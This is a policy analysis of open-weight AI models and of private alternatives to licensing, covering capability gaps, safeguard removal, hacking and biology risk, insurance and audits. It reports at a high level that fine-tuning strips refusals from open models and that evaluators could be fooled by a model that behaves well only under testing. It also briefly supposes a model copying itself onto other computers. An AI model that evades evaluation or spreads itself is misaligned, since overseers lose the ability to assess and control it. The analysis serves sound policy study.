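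Supporters of limits predicted more accurately, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the critics. Supporters mostly predicted what would happen if developers kept publishing weights, and developers did. Critics often predicted the effects of limits that nobody imposed, so those predictions weren't tested. The two predictions that came true outright were also the easiest to make, because people were already removing safeguards and making abuse images in 2023.

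### How close are open models?

Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama failed, but open models have stayed close behind closed ones. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

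The gap then grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka later calculated a figure of 93 for the same day. Dborin didn't believe the forecast himself. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, he found that the average gap had stayed just under five months for about two years.

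Other measurements also show little sign of a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another index and finds gaps ranging from 2.2 months to 9.8 months, the largest being for a DeepSeek model of December 2024. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

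The estimated gap between open and closed models depends more on the test used than on the month it is measured. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models trail by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so public tests probably make open models look better than they are. A company choosing a model to summarise its contracts won't notice much difference, but someone estimating how long it will take open models to gain a dangerous ability should give more weight to the private tests.

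### Limits that nobody imposed

The American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, is the closest thing to a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about licensing. Four years later, a Chinese company is about three months behind the best public closed model. This suggests that a limit imposed by one country delays competitors by only months, though a worldwide limit might last longer. It doesn't show that the controls did nothing, because China might have been ahead without them and smugglers got some chips through.

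Howard suggested that gamers could lend their graphics cards to train open models together, as volunteers had once lent computers to search for alien signals. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread across three continents. Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that anyone with suitable chips could join, produced a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion word-pieces. The training took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb, about one-eightieth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier. Participants relied on data-centre chips, which are much easier to track than gaming cards. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations wouldn't yet cover the project, which would need about 200 times more compute to reach it.

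The prediction about China is harder to judge because the feared result has partly occurred without the predicted cause. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record's account of the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

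China's present lead in open models didn't result from an American limit on weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against one. American companies mostly kept their best models closed for their own reasons, while Chinese companies gave theirs away. The lead therefore can't be evidence of what a ban would do. Zuckerberg's reasoning is still plausible, because a law that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo would presumably push more customers towards Kimi. The chairs themselves recommended building up American open models, as open-source advocates also want.

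The circumstances behind Matheny's worry about helping rivals have also changed. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model to answer military questions. Meta replied that the model was outdated. American open weights gave those researchers a free starting point, but there's no sign that the adapted model mattered on a battlefield, and the Chinese military can now get better open models from China.

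### What does an open model add?

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes that researchers measure marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow. A crime committed with an open model doesn't add to this risk if it would have been just as easy without the model. Researchers have to name a specific threat, find out how often it already happens and learn how well existing defences work before they can estimate what the model adds and how hard it would be to defend against that addition.

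Suppose 5% of would-be criminals succeed at some task with a search engine, 6% with a filtered closed model and 8% with an open one. The open model's marginal risk over the closed one is two percentage points. A study that tested only the open model would put the risk at eight points, four times too high.

OpenAI used a similar comparison before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model from that spring, and was only slightly better in biology than existing open models. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk.

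This method doesn't account for how small additions accumulate. If each new open model raises a criminal's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. Regulators would therefore have to compare new models with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest competitor.

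An open model differs from a closed model of equal ability mainly in its safeguards. In October 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and it then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, still warned in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

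A developer can also try to leave the dangerous ability out. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Leaving the ability out is probably the most promising safeguard for open models, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large model against a determined attacker.

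#### Abuse images

Of the harms on the scorecard, images of child sexual abuse have the clearest marginal risk. The developer of an open image model can't block or report someone who runs it at home, and that person can retrain the model on pictures of a particular child. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted more than 20,000 AI-made images posted to a single forum in one month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. It found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

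In January 2026, Grok, the closed chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, some of them children. But xAI could restrict Grok once the scandal broke, while no one can restrict an image model that people downloaded in 2022. Open-source advocates who say that open models have caused no serious harm are wrong where sexualised images are concerned. These images also pose a problem for supporters of a compute threshold, because the image models involved were trained with so little compute that no proposed threshold would have covered them.

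#### Hacking

The best-documented intrusions by AI in 2025 and 2026 involved closed models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, the July break-in at Hugging Face, and an August attack on several government organisations in an Asian country. The spies used Claude, and OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Booz Allen doesn't identify the model in the August attack.

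Public reports would contain more cases with closed models even if criminals used open ones just as often, because no developer can see what a criminal does with a model on his own machine. Anthropic found the spies because they were using its servers. The smaller number of reported cases with open models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these models have added little to the danger so far.

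Saxe gives several reasons why defenders may benefit most from wide access. They outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check software for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into nearly any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. However, he argues that attackers will avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse, and prefer open ones that they can modify. This supports his proposal to give defenders wide, monitored access to closed models, but it is a reason against releasing the same abilities as open weights. He favours releasing them anyway, partly because he thinks it risky for American companies to abandon the market for open models.

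*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows one way open models help attackers. Programmers often publish a security fix some time before users receive the update, and the fix reveals where the flaw was. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fixes that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers can partly solve this problem by shortening the delay, but companies that update their machines once a quarter can't solve it quickly.

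Nathan Lambert, a well-known advocate of open models, wrote in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. A few weeks later, the disclosure of critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software led people to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that the disruption had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products. He also concedes that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how everyone maintains software.

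Lambert's argument depends on GLM-5.3 having reached Mythos's level. The timeline in his *Open Language Models* (2026) dates the release of GLM-5.3's weights to August, which would be only four months after Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread. So Anthropic was right about the speed. It also wrote that the fallout "could be severe", and on that point Lambert's position has held up better so far.

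#### Biology

Gopal and colleagues asked 17 people to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus, using Llama 2 and a version that the researchers had trained not to refuse. The original usually refused, but the altered version gave some participants nearly all the information the researchers thought necessary. The study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't measure how much risk the model added. Participants also only gathered information, which is much easier than making a virus.

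In a larger trial in 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Some could use leading AI models and the internet, while a comparison group had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the comparison group completed the core tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The trial is the best evidence against the fear that AI already makes novices dangerous, though it tested closed models that are now well over a year old.

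Results on written tests are more worrying. In April 2025, o3 scored about 44% on a test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. Open models surpassed o3 on general measures long ago.

Their safeguards in biology are weak even before anyone removes them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though it did not measure whether the answers were correct. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a series of hacking and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither side can claim to know the marginal risk until somebody runs a trial like Active Site's using a current open model with its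 refusals removed.

### A few months' warning

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on two kinds of test. In the first, models tried 70 separate hacking problems of varying difficulty, and in the second, they tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older on the first test and nearly seven months older on the second. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

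*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a similar result for GLM-5.3 in October. But a gap of a few months can correspond to a large difference in ability. When British and American officials tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

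Closed models have since moved much further ahead. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

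AISI had switched off the model's hacking safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do with it. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. But the test is a fair guide to what people could do with an equally capable open model.

The table shows when an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, if each measured gap stayed the same.

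| Measure | Gap in months | Open match expected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Raschka) | 3 | February 2027 |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 | Late March 2027 |
| Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 | March to June 2027 |
| Hacking (Lee and Barry) | 6–7 | May to June 2027 |
| Private tests of general ability (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 | July to September 2027 |

The hacking rows, which are the most relevant, suggest spring or early summer, but these dates could easily be wrong. AISI warned in July that past gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps closed models made in April. Moonshot's decision to hold back hacking ability could also lengthen the gap, if other Chinese companies do the same and nobody undoes the limits.

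Cost wouldn't hold attackers back for long. In AISI's earlier tests, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The largest open models still need several expensive chips, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

A software company with access to the closed model now could find and fix many of the flaws in its products by spring. But a hospital that relies on a supplier for updates might not get those fixes until an equally capable open model has been released.

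### Why the absence of a disaster is weak evidence

Open-source advocates can fairly point out that people have been downloading powerful models since early 2023 and that nobody is known to have caused a mass-casualty attack with one. That record is strong evidence against the prediction that such attacks would be common, but much weaker evidence about rare events.

The roughly 3.8 years without a disaster since Llama leaked are only weak evidence on whether open models have a 10% or a 1% chance of causing one each year. The chance of seeing no disaster in that time is 67% if the 10% estimate is right and 96% if the 1% estimate is right. Someone who started out giving each estimate a 50% chance of being right would now give the 10% estimate a 41% chance.

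Even this overstates how much we can learn from the record, because most of those years involved much weaker models. GLM-5.3 has been available for about three months. If the danger began only with models that capable, the first person's chance falls from 50% to 49.4%. Nobody yet has experience with an open model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in November.

Supporters of limits can take only some comfort from this arithmetic, because it also makes false predictions hard to disprove. Someone who says each year that the next open model will be the dangerous one can never be proved wrong. The hacking forecast at least has dates. If an open model matches GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027, and successful break-ins haven't risen sharply a year after that, Saxe's claim about defenders will have passed a much harder test than any so far.

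## Could private and competing overseers replace a licensing agency?

Many critics of licensing think that insurers, auditors and standards bodies could do the agency's job. Such bodies already make rules for much of economic life and enforce them by contract, which scholars call private ordering. Polycentric governance, a broader idea developed largely by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, involves several independent centres of decision, public and private, that overlap, compete and check one another.

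### Meadows, irrigation and police

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues called American cities polycentric because dozens of small governments in each one supplied police, water and schools. Reformers wanted to merge these governments. When Elinor Ostrom compared police forces, she found that small ones usually served residents at least as well as large ones, although crime laboratories worked better on a large scale.

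Elinor Ostrom is best known for studying shared resources. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had shared resources for centuries without ruining them. Many economists had expected people to ruin a shared pasture or fishery unless the state or a private owner took control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter, and everyone could check compliance by counting the cows. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), reports that letting people talk to each other reduced overuse in experiments. It also uses large studies of forests and of irrigation in Nepal to dispute the belief that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

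Her lasting cases had several features in common, and frontier AI has few of them.

| Common feature | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Partly, since few companies can train a frontier model but anyone can download open weights |
| Users can see each other cheating | Hardly, since companies train and test models in private |
| Penalties start small and grow | Yes for minor failures, but they come too late after a catastrophe |
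| Those affected help make the rules | No, since nearly everyone at risk is an outsider |
| Users suffer if they overuse the resource | Partly, since most victims of a disaster would be strangers |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Partly, since antitrust law might treat a joint pause as collusion |

Ostrom's work gives little support to leaving frontier developers to govern themselves. A herder who overgrazes a meadow damages it slowly, in full view of neighbours who also depend on it, whereas an AI developer could do its worst damage suddenly, to people who have never dealt with it. Even in farming, Ostrom didn't argue for leaving local groups to govern themselves alone. In her larger cases, they worked within regional and national institutions that handled what the local groups couldn't.

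### Private regulators that compete for customers

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a design of this kind in December 2019, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, but may choose which one and switch. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects the company and can fine it. If the regulator's results fall short of the goal, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

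In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) see new investment as the main benefit of licensing private regulators. Governments struggle to hire the best engineers and aren't good at inventing testing tools, but start-ups would build such tools if companies had to buy them. The government would also have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. And countries wouldn't have to agree on technical standards, because each could license the regulators that met its own goals.

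These benefits are much smaller at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers couldn't support a competitive market in regulators, and a government with only a handful of developers to watch saves little by watching regulators instead.

The goal is also harder to measure. A government can count car accidents and see which private regulator's customers have too many, but it can't wait for engineered pandemics to happen before judging a regulator. For models that might help terrorists make biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts decide whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. A licensing agency would have to make almost the same judgement. The rule would cover open-weight developers too, so a volunteer project at the frontier would need a paid overseer.

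### A certificate in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would make oversight voluntary for developers. A government commission licenses private bodies, which write safety standards and certify the developers who choose to join and pay. In return, victims can't sue a certified developer when its customers misuse the model. If a certifier is negligent, it loses its licence and the developers it certified lose this protection. Nobody needs permission to train or publish a model, and developers who don't join can still be sued as before.

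California's SB 813 began as a bill of this type. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original version, in which certification was a defence against any claim for injury or property damage except for intentional misconduct. The committee's staff warned that immunity makes people less careful. They also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its plaintiffs' lawyers, who seldom agree, both opposed the bill.

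Legislators then weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. They later removed the presumption too, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization", but doesn't require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

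The bill's history shows how hard it is to decide how much legal protection certified developers should get. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and certification would cost it $35 million, mostly for extra safety work. Full immunity would save it $50 million, so it would get certified, but its victims would get nothing. A presumption that defeats half the claims would save it only $25 million, so it would not get certified unless the safety work also prevented enough accidents to make up the difference. California's final law offers developers less protection than either.

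Other legislatures are still pursuing the idea. Ohio's HB 628 would give verified models a rebuttable presumption against liability, according to the Ohio Legislature. Connecticut has approved a pilot programme, Fathom reports, while the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered only a study. A federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, is closer to a regulatory market because it would require large frontier developers to hire verifiers licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a verifier who found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

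### What an insurer can and can't do

Under the insurance design, courts and legislatures decide what harm a developer must pay for. An insurer inspects the developer, sets conditions, and charges a premium that falls as safety improves. The insurer then pays victims up to the limit of the policy. The best argument for this design is that an insurer, unlike an official or an auditor, loses its own money if it misjudges the danger.

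That argument is weaker for the largest harms because insurance policies cap what they pay. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof firm, a safety measure that cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point was worth an expected $5 billion to society. To an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion, the same measure is worth only $5 million, so the insurer won't offer a larger discount than that. The insurer now has the judgment-proof problem that the developer had. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is 0.03% of $1 trillion.

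Insurers also need losses to be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, its bill will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and any failure would hit them all at once, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a production line's miscalibrated vision system passing thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

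Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses by not excluding them. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms offered insurers an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, Lyons reports. By August more insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude such risks (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The market is still divided, and most insurers' policies don't mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

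Some new companies combine insurance with inspection. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor has raised $10 million, which may be enough to cover a bank whose agent sends money to the wrong account but is far too little for a frontier developer whose agent attacks a hospital system.

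Supporters of insurance can reply that exclusions are normal when a risk is new. Insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, then built a large market for separate cyber policies. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that insurers can't price AI risk until it is clear who is legally liable. Both replies are reasonable for everyday losses, but insurers have usually needed the state's help to cover the most extreme ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay most of the cost of a very large attack.

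### Four private overseers and their records

Fire insurers, shipowners, nuclear utilities and bond investors have all relied on private bodies to check for danger. These bodies differ most in who pays them and in whether one member's failure hurts the others.

| Overseer | Who pays? | Does one failure hurt the others? | What did the state do? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers at first, manufacturers now | It hurt the insurers who founded it | Wrote its standards into building and workplace rules | Good, but hard to measure |
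| Ship classification societies | Marine insurers at first, shipowners now | A little | Inspected ships in port | Mixed |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | All US nuclear utilities jointly | Very much | Licensed reactors and could close them | Strong |
| Credit-rating agencies before 2008 | Bond issuers, since the 1970s | Hardly | Required ratings but barely checked them | Failed |

Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers paid an electrical engineer to test new electrical equipment. The insurers wanted honest tests because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers pay for the tests now, but UL has so many customers that it can survive losing one, and people soon find out if a tester has approved a faulty toaster. Nobody has a good estimate of how many fires UL prevented, because wiring and building codes improved at the same time.

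Even UL can be fooled. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the circuit-breaker maker had obtained UL approvals by deception. Its breakers were already in millions of American homes. AI evaluators face a similar problem if a model behaves well only during testing.

Ship classification societies inspect hulls and engines. The oldest, now Lloyd's Register, grew in 1760 out of a London coffee house where insurers paid for a list of which ships were sound. Later, shipowners began to pay, and some moved to another society when theirs demanded expensive repairs. The tanker *Erika* changed societies in 1998, broke in two off Brittany the next year and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts convicted RINA, the Italian society that had passed the ship.

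The main societies had by then agreed that an owner who switches societies must still complete the repairs the old one required. Port inspectors also publish how often they detain ships each society has approved. Losses of large ships have fallen from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to a few dozen, though better navigation must explain some of the decline. Competition between overseers seems to work better when someone else checks their results and customers can't escape a bad report by switching overseers.

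Rating agencies had neither safeguard. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 paper. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers, and Standard & Poor's ratings rose to the same level once it charged them too. This is unusually direct evidence that who pays affects the ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark note that the law deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes.

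### Hostages of each other

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Executives feared that another accident would close every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. INPO's inspectors visit each plant, grade it, and tell the chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's own insurer has charged lower premiums to plants with better grades.

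In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the early 2000s it usually went the whole year without an unexpected shutdown. Federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. Both INPO and the federal regulator also missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers found in 2002.

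The companies INPO inspects pay for it, just as bond issuers pay rating agencies, but they pay jointly and can't switch to a more lenient rival. INPO has the best record of the private overseers discussed here, and it is a monopoly, which is awkward for libertarians who hope competition will improve oversight.

INPO also had the backing of a powerful regulator. For years, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors how bad its management was, and the top executives left.

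Frontier developers also have some stake in each other's safety, since a disaster at one would probably bring harsh laws for all. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and could share safety lessons without losing customers. The AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, shares research and information about threats but doesn't grade its members' safety.

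Congress could strengthen developers' shared interest, as it did for reactor owners. If a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's $500 million of insurance, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion after an accident at any of them, the pool could reach $100 billion. That is only 1% of the $10 trillion cost of a severe pandemic, but each developer would have reason to care what the others were doing, because it could owe up to $20 billion for another's accident.

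### Shopping for a lenient overseer

A company that can choose its overseer may choose the most lenient one. Suppose a private regulator has a licence worth $30 million and earns $3 million a year from a developer that will leave if it doesn't pass a test. The regulator profits from passing the developer anyway unless the government has at least a 10% chance of noticing and revoking the licence. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and argue that governments must check the results and make the threat of revocation credible. They add that rival regulators would have a reason to report one another.

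How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, warns against rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would behave well while regulators looked hard, so the regulators would catch nobody, earn nothing and stop looking. The study recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

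Illinois will be the first state to test whether such problems affect AI audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require no such audit (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue (Carahsoft).

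The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and has good internal controls. The law mostly requires the developer to write a safety plan and follow it, so an auditor could truthfully pass a company that had followed a weak plan. Although the fee can't depend on the result, the developer still chooses whom to hire next year, which gives auditors the same reason to please their customers that rating agencies had.

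An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and colleagues describe changing the rules for a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of changing who paid the auditors.

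Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggested something similar for AI, with government money or a common fund for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, already relies on donations and doesn't charge developers for evaluations, but it can examine only what they agree to show it. There are still few evaluators of any kind. The same committee quotes business groups that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Those groups were opposing an auditing bill and had an interest in saying this, but a shortage would make it harder for Illinois to insist on good auditors.

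### The developer who won't join

The villagers Ostrom studied could exclude a herder who broke the rules, but nobody can exclude an AI developer who works abroad or publishes weights anonymously. One such developer could harm people everywhere, even if all the others are careful.

Private overseers can still put pressure on developers who want to sell their models. Ports turn away ships without valid certificates, and a hospital or bank could likewise refuse a model that no recognised auditor had checked. Such refusals have little effect on someone who gives a model away and wants nothing in return. Hadfield and Clark admit that governments will struggle to control bad actors as open weights spread. But a national licensing agency has the same problem, so the spread of open weights is a reason to prefer licensing only where the state can do something a private body can't, such as force a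 company to stop a training run.

Open-source advocates have a different reason to be wary of private overseers. An insurer might refuse to cover an open-weight model because nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. If the law required insurance before release, the refusal would amount to a ban, and the developer might have no official to appeal to. The First Amendment generally doesn't bind private companies, so an insurer could also drop a developer because it disliked the model's political answers.

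### How much state is left?

| Design | What the state still has to do | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Set goals, license regulators, check them, and make developers hire one | Detailed rules and tests |
| Certificate for legal protection | License certifiers and limit lawsuits | Standards, and the choice to join |
| Liability insurance | Define liability, perhaps require cover, and probably pay for extreme losses | Premiums and safety conditions |
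| Audits as in Illinois | Require the audit and punish violations | The safety plan and the choice of auditor |

All of these arrangements require less state power than an agency that approves each model, but they all still depend on the state. A regulatory market requires the most state power of them. Its government would need enough technical experts to tell a good private regulator from a bad one, which is much of the expertise a licensing agency would need.

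Libertarians would gain some protection from political pressure, because officials would no longer judge individual models. In June 2026 one government department could remove Fable with a private letter. If five private regulators could each approve a model, an official who wanted to punish its developer would have to pressure all five. This protection disappears if the official can revoke the regulators' licences at will, so regulators, like developers, would need published standards and access to the courts.

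Every design is slowest at responding to emergencies. Lawsuits take years, auditors visit once a year, and an insurer's main threat is to cancel the policy. If a model began copying itself onto other companies' computers, somebody would need the legal power to have it shut down within hours. A government that chose private overseers would still have to decide who holds that power and how soon a court must review its use.
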